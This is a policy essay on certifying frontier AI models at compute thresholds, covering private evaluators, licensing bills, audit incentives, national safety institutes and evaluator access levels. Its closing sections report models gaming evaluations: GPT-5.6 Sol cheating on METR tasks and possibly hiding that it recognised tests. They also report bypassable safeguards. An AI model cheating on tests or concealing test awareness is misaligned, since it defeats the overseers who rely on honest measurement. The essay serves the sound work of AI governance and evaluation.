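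Private evaluators can find problems, but they have much less success in getting anyone to act. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three co-authors examined 449 evaluation reports that independent organisations, academics and government institutes published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings of significant risk (86%), they found no specific, proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of the problems without announcing it, so 86% is an upper limit on the share that went unaddressed. Of the 211 adverse findings that the team could follow into public policy, 40 had some documented effect, and only one led to binding action.

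Good evaluators also don't necessarily make good certifiers. The UK AI Security Institute considers the science too young for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe, and a compute gate would require more than that.

### From regulatory markets to the FRONTIER Act

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the main theory of licensed private oversight for AI, called "regulatory markets", partly with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government sets the required outcomes and licenses private regulators, and each AI developer must buy oversight from one of them. The private regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving the outcomes, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay critical of the current versions, fairly states the rationale, which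 is that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and detailed rules go out of date as the technology changes.

American bills call the private regulators independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The schemes differ in how much they demand of developers.

| Scheme | Who licenses or accredits | Position of developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | US Commerce Department | Compulsory for the very largest | In House committees in September 2026 |
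| California SB 813 | State attorney general | Voluntary, with a shield from tort liability | Failed in the latest session |
| Connecticut pilot | State consumer-protection department, up to five IVOs | Voluntary, with some help in court | Became law in spring 2026 |
| Virginia study | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Report due by 1 November 2026 |

In *Chapter 426*, the Virginia General Assembly only asks a state commission whether a framework for IVOs would be worthwhile and, if so, whether licensing them is feasible and which agency could do it. California's bill would have gone much further by having the accredited private body also write the standards that developers had to meet.

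The federal bill is the closest of these to a gate. Republicans and Democrats introduced it together on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still before two House committees in September. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply its IVO rules to developers of models above 10^26 FLOP if, over three years, they have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs. An applicant would have to submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep its methods current, and show that it is independent of the AI industry.

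Each developer then hires a licensed IVO. The developer must give it prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the IVO must report any important limits on that access. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before officials see it. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will correct any weaknesses, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that plan is enough. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can order the developer to stop.

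The IVO does two of the three jobs at a compute gate, testing and reviewing, but it does not sign, and training can continue without anyone's signature. The section on IVOs sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or misreporting, but none for receiving a bad assessment, so a developer could keep training until the Secretary intervened.

The bill's definition of acceptable risk would also cause problems at a gate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An IVO would therefore have to estimate a model's benefits as well as its dangers, and someone who expects AI to cure cancer could accept a great deal of risk. The Chinese government would have little reason to accept an American firm's estimate of benefits that might go mostly to Americans. A fixed ceiling on risk, like the one-in-ten-million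 figure in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, is at least a standard that two states could both apply.

### When the client pays

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR does not take funding from frontier laboratories. Critics point instead to personal ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR. Companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former laboratory staff are well suited to the work. Such ties may still create a conflict of interest, but a rule that excluded everyone who has them might leave nobody qualified.

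Under the FRONTIER Act, though, the largest developers would pay their evaluators directly. The bill addresses the most obvious conflicts of interest in a separate yearly audit of whether a company follows its own safety framework. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. For IVOs, the bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. Even a fixed fee gives an IVO a reason to be lenient if the client can hire another one next year.

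There is evidence of this problem in credit ratings, where companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors, and found that the ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt judged the debt more accurately than the team that dealt with new business.

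The best evidence on how to fix this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) draws on two years of work with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to requalify every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught cheating could lose its certificate.

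The reports were close to worthless, and all sides knew it. Plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them. In the plants that kept the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the reported figures were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

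The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put half under a new system. Plants in this half were randomly assigned an auditor instead of choosing their own. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of the work and a modest profit. Independent technicians returned unannounced to a random 20% of the audited sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports matched these back-checks.

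Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit (a fall of 23 percentage points). A separate survey about six months after the last audit found that average pollution at the plants they audited had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, mostly because the worst polluters had cut back. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which gave those plants good reason to do so.

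Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each auditor's reports across the two systems, so the same people were reporting less honestly in some factories than in others. This suggests governments should worry more about who hires an evaluator than about finding evaluators of unusual integrity.

### Would the Gujarat reforms work at a compute gate?

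Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. They introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, although they have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. A government that adopted only the cheapest changes would not know whether they would work without the others.

Repeat measurement should carry over well to capability tests, because a frozen copy of a model does not change between tests, whereas a factory's waste water can. If a second team gets the model to complete a dangerous task that the first team reported it could not do, the first team either lacked skill or did not try hard enough, and the authority can cut its fee or revoke its licence. But an opinion that a model trained with ten times the compute would be safe cannot be checked against a second measurement, at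 least until somebody has trained that model. A bonus for accuracy would therefore work for capability tests but not for the forecast that the gate depends on.

The small number of audits is a bigger difficulty. Suppose five developers each submit evidence twice a year. If the authority repeated a random fifth of the audits, as in Gujarat, it would check two of the ten each year, and an evaluator who did two lenient audits would have a 64% chance (0.8²) of escaping a check on both. It would also take years to collect enough cases to tell bias from bad luck. With so few audits, the authority should repeat the decisive tests in every one.

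A second team of evaluators would presumably be affordable. A fund of $100 million a year for all evaluators would cost about as much as one developer loses when 100,000 H100 chips sit idle for three weeks. Finding the people would be harder, because the second team would come from the same small community as the first.

Random assignment is also less effective in a tiny market. It stops a developer from shopping for a lenient evaluator, but with only four evaluators, each would expect to be assigned to every developer again before long and would still want access, research contracts and perhaps jobs from all of them. In Gujarat, by contrast, an auditor who annoyed one factory had hundreds of others to work for. Random assignment could also match an evaluator that knows about hacking with a model whose main danger is biological, so the authority would need to choose a lead evaluator at random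 and let it bring in specialists. The FRONTIER Act already allows this kind of subcontracting, with the lead IVO responsible for the whole assessment.

A compute gate would improve on Gujarat's audit system in one respect, because an adverse report would automatically keep the compute limit where it was. That would deal with the inaction Casper's team found, but the evaluator would face far more pressure than any Indian factory could exert. An adverse report might cost the developer billions of dollars, and if the limit rises for everyone at once, its rivals would want a favourable report just as much.

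### Licences, insurance or a common fund

Supporters of IVOs rely on the licence to keep verifiers honest. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, wants a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes and are free to improve their methods, rather than having to apply a single test fixed in law. The FRONTIER Act follows this logic by requiring the government to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection. The exception is when the IVO had warned of the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer ignored it, which gives IVOs a strong reason to write down every doubt. The Act also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether the IVO market is independent and large enough.

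A threat to revoke a firm's licence is only credible if the government can do without the firm. After the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four large audit firms remained. When one of them, KPMG, admitted to criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters in 2005, US prosecutors deferred the charges amid wide concern that a conviction would leave only three. A government with two or three qualified evaluators of frontier models could easily face the same problem, and closing an evaluator might also delay every developer waiting at the gate.

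The FRONTIER Act also protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules would be protected. Small non-profits probably wouldn't take on the work without some protection of this kind. But with this protection, an IVO that passes a dangerous model risks its licence and reputation, and hardly any money.

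The essay in AI Frontiers, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) republished, proposes to reverse this by requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers stake their own capital on their risk assessments. An insurer might hire the same evaluators, but it would want an accurate report because one that was too lenient would cost it money. A developer could still look for the cheapest insurer, but an insurer that charged too little would eventually lose money.

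Insurance works best for harms that are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay for. US law requires nuclear operators to carry about $500 million of private cover per site and to share further costs through a pool, but caps their liability at roughly $16 billion. A pandemic that began with an AI model's help could cost trillions, bankrupting the insurer long before it had paid for its error. Losses beyond what an insurer can pay give it no further reason to be careful, yet those are the losses a compute gate most needs to prevent. Insurers also have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic AI risk to work from, according to a commentary in Fortune, which expects independent verification to make an insurance market possible. If that's right, verification has to come first, and compulsory insurance could add to evaluators' work but not replace it at the first few gates.

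For catastrophic risks, paying evaluators from a common fund is the more promising remedy. According to Fathom, the policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 calls for pooled funding and for safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. OpenAI's proposals would let developers hire their own auditors. With a common fund, an evaluator's income would not depend on satisfying the developer, provided that developers had to pay into the fund and had no control over how the authority spent it. If developers could withhold their contributions after a bad year, evaluators would still depend on keeping them satisfied as a group.

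Fathom itself wants verification to be compulsory where the stakes are catastrophic, and acknowledges that a competitive marketplace is better suited to the voluntary tier. Competition between verifiers helps improve methods, and an authority could preserve some of it by paying several teams to test the same model and rewarding the one that finds the most problems. But it should not let developers choose their verifiers. The industry would resist this, judging by its response to milder plans. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports objections to an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, even though developers would typically have picked and paid their own verifiers under that draft.

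## What can national safety institutes do?

An authority that pays private evaluators and assigns them to developers needs staff who can judge their work. Those staff could also test the models directly, and several governments have set up bodies to do this since 2023. As of December 2026, none of these bodies has an express legal power to stop a training run, and the two with the most experience of testing frontier models cannot stop a release either.

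### Who has testers and who has powers

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British science ministry, is probably the strongest tester. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its staff at more than three times CAISI's and its funding at almost six times CAISI's, which implies about $90 million a year. OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's published account of Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found, though CAISI may have shared its findings privately.

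The institute has no regulatory powers, so it relies on companies' cooperation and its ties inside government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 the government appointed an interim director from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The US government has reportedly asked companies to withhold models from UK testers.

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. According to CyberScoop, it tests models for dangers such as offensive hacking skills and help with biological or nuclear weapons. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and a government modernisation fund has lent it another $10 million over two years. By November 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but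 the older name is still more familiar.

The European Union has more power and less testing experience. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office had just over 125 staff in 2025, many of them lawyers and policy specialists, and that year it offered about €9 million to contractors who could help it test for dangerous capabilities. Its powers also apply only to the European market, so an American company could continue training its next model even if the office kept the current one from European customers.

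China also controls releases. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The technical standard for these assessments deals mostly with content. For example, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions the authorities think it should refuse. The rules exempt research and development that doesn't serve the public in China, so a laboratory can train a model and use it internally without registering. China's nearest equivalent to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and state think tanks that began work in 2025 and has no regulatory powers.

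| Body | Size | Power over a release | Power over a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80–90 million a year | None | None |
| CAISI (US) | $10 million a year plus a loan | None of its own | None |
| National Security Agency (US) | Classified | None under the 2026 executive order | None |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff in 2025 | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | None express |
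| Cyberspace Administration of China | No reliable figure for AI | Can refuse to register a public service | None |

### How Washington blocked two models

In the United States, the officials who test models now work less closely with the officials who make decisions about them. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.

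President Trump then signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gives a group of departments 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

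The Treasury, the NSA and the agency that protects civilian networks lead this work. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through NIST, and the order doesn't mention CAISI. The tests cover hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, even if it could help design a pathogen. The order also rules out using its testing provisions as authority for compulsory licences.

Ten days later the government required a licence anyway, under export-control law. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the episode in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models and use them to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any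 foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Mythos or Fable. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the original order as part of an ad hoc regulatory regime. Also on 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic the following week. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

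The order's legal basis was weak, or at least new. Mayer Brown finds that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Three of the department's advisory opinions had suggested that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls. One of Anthropic's customers sued. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) examined it.

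CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Political officials had more influence. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles helped reopen communication with the company.

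So a government without a licensing law can still halt a release quickly. But the order covered only access to two finished models, and Anthropic could still train larger ones. A US compute gate would need a firmer legal basis, almost certainly an act of Congress.

### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the pause as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. Fall left in July, three months after his appointment. That month NIST announced a separate evaluation platform. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it will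 use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

The order's deadline for the voluntary framework was 1 August, and the White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the measurements or the start date. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, notes that the announcement came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the government still had not published the framework. Participating companies presumably know the terms, but other governments would have no way to judge what a pass means.

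On 29 September the White House added an accord on "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. This accord is also voluntary, and Trump called for "tremendous self-policing". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

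ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, found that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. The centre, CAISI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others hope that working closer to the president will bring it more attention and money.

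### Which tests should a state run itself?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) considers whether states should do the testing in principle by looking at who audits what in nine existing regimes, mostly American. The regimes cover civil aircraft airworthiness, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, ratings of financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, at government contractors and in the power grid.

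For each regime, they scored the industry and the audit on how uncertain and severe the risks are, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, how sensitive the information is, how rare the necessary skills are, how concentrated the market is and how much the public cares. The scores rest on rough proxies, such as the number of Google News results for public concern. They then compared the scores with how much of the auditing a public body does.

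Public bodies do more of the assessment where the stakes are high and there are few companies. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public inspectors gather evidence alongside the operator's staff, and a public body judges it. Radio devices are far more numerous and less dangerous, so private laboratories do most of the assessment.

From these cases Stein and colleagues derive a procedure in three steps:

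1. Decide whether the audit is critical. It is unless the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skill and access to do it, or could acquire them efficiently. A large number of routine audits favours private firms, provided that they don't need sensitive information.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths fit the answers.

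One proposal for frontier AI divides the work by type of test. The state would take a direct part in tests for critical risks that require partial or full access to a model's internals (grey-box and white-box tests), because the methods are unsettled and the results could show an attacker what to do. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's governance, most of its security and its scores on standard benchmarks.

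Tests at a compute gate would be critical by almost every criterion. Only a handful of developers would apply, so even a slow public body could handle the audits. But the first step of the procedure also allows outside auditors appointed by the state, so METR or Apollo could still do sensitive work if the authority chose and paid them. The procedure rules out the FRONTIER Act's arrangement, in which developers choose their own auditors.

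The study is better evidence of what governments do than of what works, because it didn't measure whether the regimes prevent harm. It assumes that a regime works well when the type of auditor suits the risk. By its measures, aviation has one of the highest levels of public involvement, even though the FAA left most of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing.

Stein and colleagues also find that public bodies in several industries learned from direct access, wrote clearer standards and later passed routine audits to private firms. The state could do the same over successive gates. It would run the decisive tests at the first few, and could contract out a test once two teams could run it and get the same answer.

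### How many people would it take?

Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of full-time staff for AI audits. They call the estimate rough, having scaled the staff of regulators in comparable industries to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion a year. The industry has since far outgrown that figure. They assume that examining a single threat could take up to a dozen people, and note that more than 70% of the FDA's auditing staff are technical specialists.

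A simple calculation for a gate gives a similar answer. Suppose five developers each submit a model, and the authority tests each one for four threats: biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. With a dozen people per threat, each model needs 48 testers. If all five models arrive by the same date, as *Rolling Thresholds* proposes, testing them at the same time takes 240 people. Testing them one after another would need fewer people but more time. These figures exclude the staff who review safety cases or inspect data centres.

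CAISI could not do this on its present budget. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about what a developer would lose in two days if 100,000 H100 chips sat idle.

### What a regulator would sign

Salvador's *Certified Safe* shows how a national regulator could certify frontier models. It adapts the FAA's process for certifying new types of aircraft, and gives the developer and the regulator separate jobs at each stage.

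| Stage | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Describes the model, the timetable and the capabilities it expects, and agrees to safety and security measures | Verifies the measures and grants a training authorisation |
| During training | Plans experiments to show that the model meets each requirement | Monitors the run and sets the requirements, known as the certification basis |
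| After training | Shows that the model complies | Verifies the experiments and decides whether the model complies (the compliance finding) |
| Deployment | Keeps to the conditions, including continuing safety and security measures | Issues a deployment card that sets the legal conditions of use |

The developer and the regulator together write the certification basis and the plan for meeting it. This uses the developer's knowledge of its model, but it also lets the developer argue for requirements it can easily meet. Setting the main requirements before training begins would reduce this problem, with room to add more if the model has unexpected skills.

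The training authorisation is the most important approval at a compute gate. The regulator would have to withhold authorisation for any larger model until the current models have been found compliant. It would also have to forbid internal use of a model before that finding. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use among the main challenges to the scheme.

The permission covers models nobody has trained yet, a problem that monitoring during training could ease. Salvador suggests estimating capabilities at checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) to see how predictable and manageable progress is. In a run of 10^27 FLOP, the regulator could require a pause and a test at 2×10^26 and again at 5×10^26. Each decision would then cover a two- or two-and-a-half-fold increase in compute instead of a tenfold one, like the dose steps in early drug trials. An unfinished model may lack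 skills that later training would bring out, so a reassuring test result would be weaker evidence than a worrying one.

The compute limit should stay in place until somebody signs off on raising it, even if the regulator misses a deadline. If a missed deadline opened the gate, a developer would benefit from overloading the regulator with documents, and a government could open the gate by cutting the regulator's staff. The US drug law of 1938 had such a default, letting a company sell a drug if the FDA did not reject it as unsafe within 60 days. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

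*Certified Safe* cites American aviation's safety record as evidence for the regulatory model. It counts two deaths on commercial flights between 2010 and its publication in 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. This count excludes the two 737 MAX crashes because both happened abroad, on foreign airlines. An aircraft certified by the FAA can kill people who have no say in how the FAA works, and a frontier model could do the same on a much larger scale.

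The scheme also depends on tests that don't exist yet, so a regulator could have a clear procedure for signing and still lack good grounds to sign. Salvador says the main challenges include compiling a complete list of requirements that would make a model safe to deploy and designing reliable experiments to show that a model meets each one. Salvador urges agencies and companies to start on both now.

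### Pay, people and access

Salaries on the main US federal pay scale are capped just below $200,000 a year, while a leading AI laboratory can offer an experienced researcher several times that, plus shares. CAISI has still attracted some very good people, and Transformer reports that many consider its technical talent among the strongest in Washington. In July, Transformer named Paul Christiano, now on the board of OpenAI's foundation, as CAISI's head of AI safety. Governments want people who have built frontier models, but these people tend to come from the companies they will judge and often go back to them. Banning staff from working for a developer for a year or two after they leave would help, but it would make recruitment harder unless the government paid them during that period.

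The government could avoid the pay scale by using a federally funded research and development centre, a laboratory that it funds and a university or non-profit runs. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the work, and proposes creating such a centre under the Commerce Department.

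The AI Security and Innovation Act, which Congress has considered, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules currently allow. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks this would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, a little better and on a slightly larger scale. That would fall far short of running a compute gate. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million and put CAISI in charge of licensing independent verification organisations.

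Fees from developers could pay for much more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and drug companies' fees fund around two-thirds of the FDA's work on human medicines. But fees bring some dependence on the industry. Congress must renew the FDA's fees roughly every five years, after the agency negotiates its performance targets with drug companies. A gate regulator would do better with a long-term levy, set by law, that developers owe whether or not they apply for certification.

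National institutes depend on voluntary access to models, and more money won't solve that problem. A company that dislikes a finding can offer less access next time, which gives testers a reason to soften their criticism. Testing under the American framework also begins shortly before release, so it misses any model that a company keeps for internal use. The EU has shown that a legislature can make access compulsory. A compute gate could use a simpler rule, under which a developer that refuses to show its current model gets no permission to train a larger one.

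### Politics and secrecy

The dispute over Mythos and Fable could have ended the same way even if CAISI had been ten times larger, because nobody had to take its findings into account. A law could require the authority to publish the institute's conclusion before signing. Politicians could still overrule the testers, but they would have to do it openly and give reasons that a court could examine.

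Statutory independence is the usual remedy for political pressure. The law gives the regulator's leaders fixed terms and lets the government remove them only for serious cause, which makes interference harder but does not rule it out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had such protection for decades, yet President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a reason. A future president could put the same pressure on an AI regulator to let a model through the gate, with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake for the companies awaiting certification.

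Political direction can also make a regulator too harsh. The administration that blocked Anthropic's models had an openly hostile relationship with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly expressed his disdain for it. The security concern may have been genuine, but the government hadn't published the order or a standard, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

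There are good reasons to keep the test questions and the worst results secret. A published set of hacking tasks could end up in the next model's training data, and a detailed account of a failure could help an attacker. Publishing the method, the passing threshold or the reasons for a decision carries much less risk. Gray Swan's public tracker already works this way.

The executive order is more secretive than that. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that existing research centres, such as those at MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, assess the standards as third parties. These centres have secure premises and cleared staff, and restrictions on outside work keep them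 from depending on developers' money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

This proposal is sensible and seems to add little cost. It would do more to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure, because the Defense Department would choose the assessors and already gives them much of their work. A foreign government would probably see them as part of the American military establishment.

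### When the state wants to win

Governments also have conflicts of interest. Executive Order 14409 commits the United States to "global AI dominance" in its opening section, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The Commerce Department's mission is to create the conditions for economic growth, which is one reason some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to another department, such as Energy, War or State. Energy and War have useful experience with dangerous technology, but both also have military uses for powerful models.

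A government has more reason than a company to be strict about dangers to its own population, because it would have to deal with a pandemic caused by an AI system, while the company's losses stop at bankruptcy. Governments have much less reason to be strict about skills that mainly threaten their rivals. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its work, so a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to it, though dangerous in other hands. The agency may test such a model competently and still want to keep the results and the model to itself.

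The United States has dealt with a similar conflict. The Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. By the 1970s many people no longer trusted it to regulate an industry it was trying to expand, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave civilian safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The same split would suit AI. A civilian regulator with no duty to promote the industry would certify frontier models, and the intelligence agencies would contribute expertise and classified tests.

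But the 1974 reform left the weapons programme outside the new regulator's authority. If a compute gate followed that precedent, a government could hold its companies to 10^26 FLOP while its military trained a larger model in secret, or hired one of those companies to do it. Other states would expect this and might prepare to do the same. A national regulator would need authority over government training runs as well as private ones. Even then, its officials would have to refuse permission to their own country's armed forces.

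## What access do evaluators need, and how can it be given without leaking the model?

Even a regulator with authority over every training run would need to find out what each model can do, and how well it could do so depends partly on how much access its testers have. As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside testers of leading proprietary models had little more than black-box access, meaning they could send prompts and read the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main arguments against relying on this kind of access.

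An auditor who can only prompt the system can't cover all the possible prompts, so the verdict depends on which ones the auditor happens to try. The auditor also can't study the system's parts separately, so it may be unclear whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. A thief who copied the weights would not have the filter. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to answer them better without fixing the underlying flaw.

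### What each level of access supports

Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access, and add "outside-the-box" access to records of how a developer built and used the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers the methods each level allows and what could leak.

| Access | What testers can do | What a clean result supports | What could leak |
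|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts, read answers and sometimes the model's written reasoning | No danger appeared with the prompts they tried | Mostly the answers |
| Grey-box | See the probability of each possible next word and some internal activity, fine-tune on their own data | None appeared after extra training either | Design details, such as the width of the model's layers |
| White-box | Read and change all internal activity, use any training method | The strongest known attacks failed too | Possibly the weights |
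| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, logs and internal test results | The developer's account matches its records | Training methods and security arrangements |

Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues say it requires something close to white-box access. A law that gave evaluators "grey-box access" might therefore not let them fine-tune the model, so it should list the permitted methods.

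*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly on the grounds that the results accurately reflect how the system would behave in practice. That argument has become weaker as models have learned to recognise tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that, when Apollo examined GPT-5.6 Sol, the model mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. Its visible reasoning can't show whether it was worse at noticing tests or noticed them without writing it down.

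Testers with black-box access may also get different versions of a model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several, including one with the external biological filters off and one with no biological safeguards. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them, so a tester with only the finished product would have missed the weakness. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request even without the filters.

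But deeper access to a model doesn't guarantee a usable result. METR (2026) had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and could read its raw reasoning. It tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR trusted none of these figures. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, relying partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI.

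### Does looking inside help?

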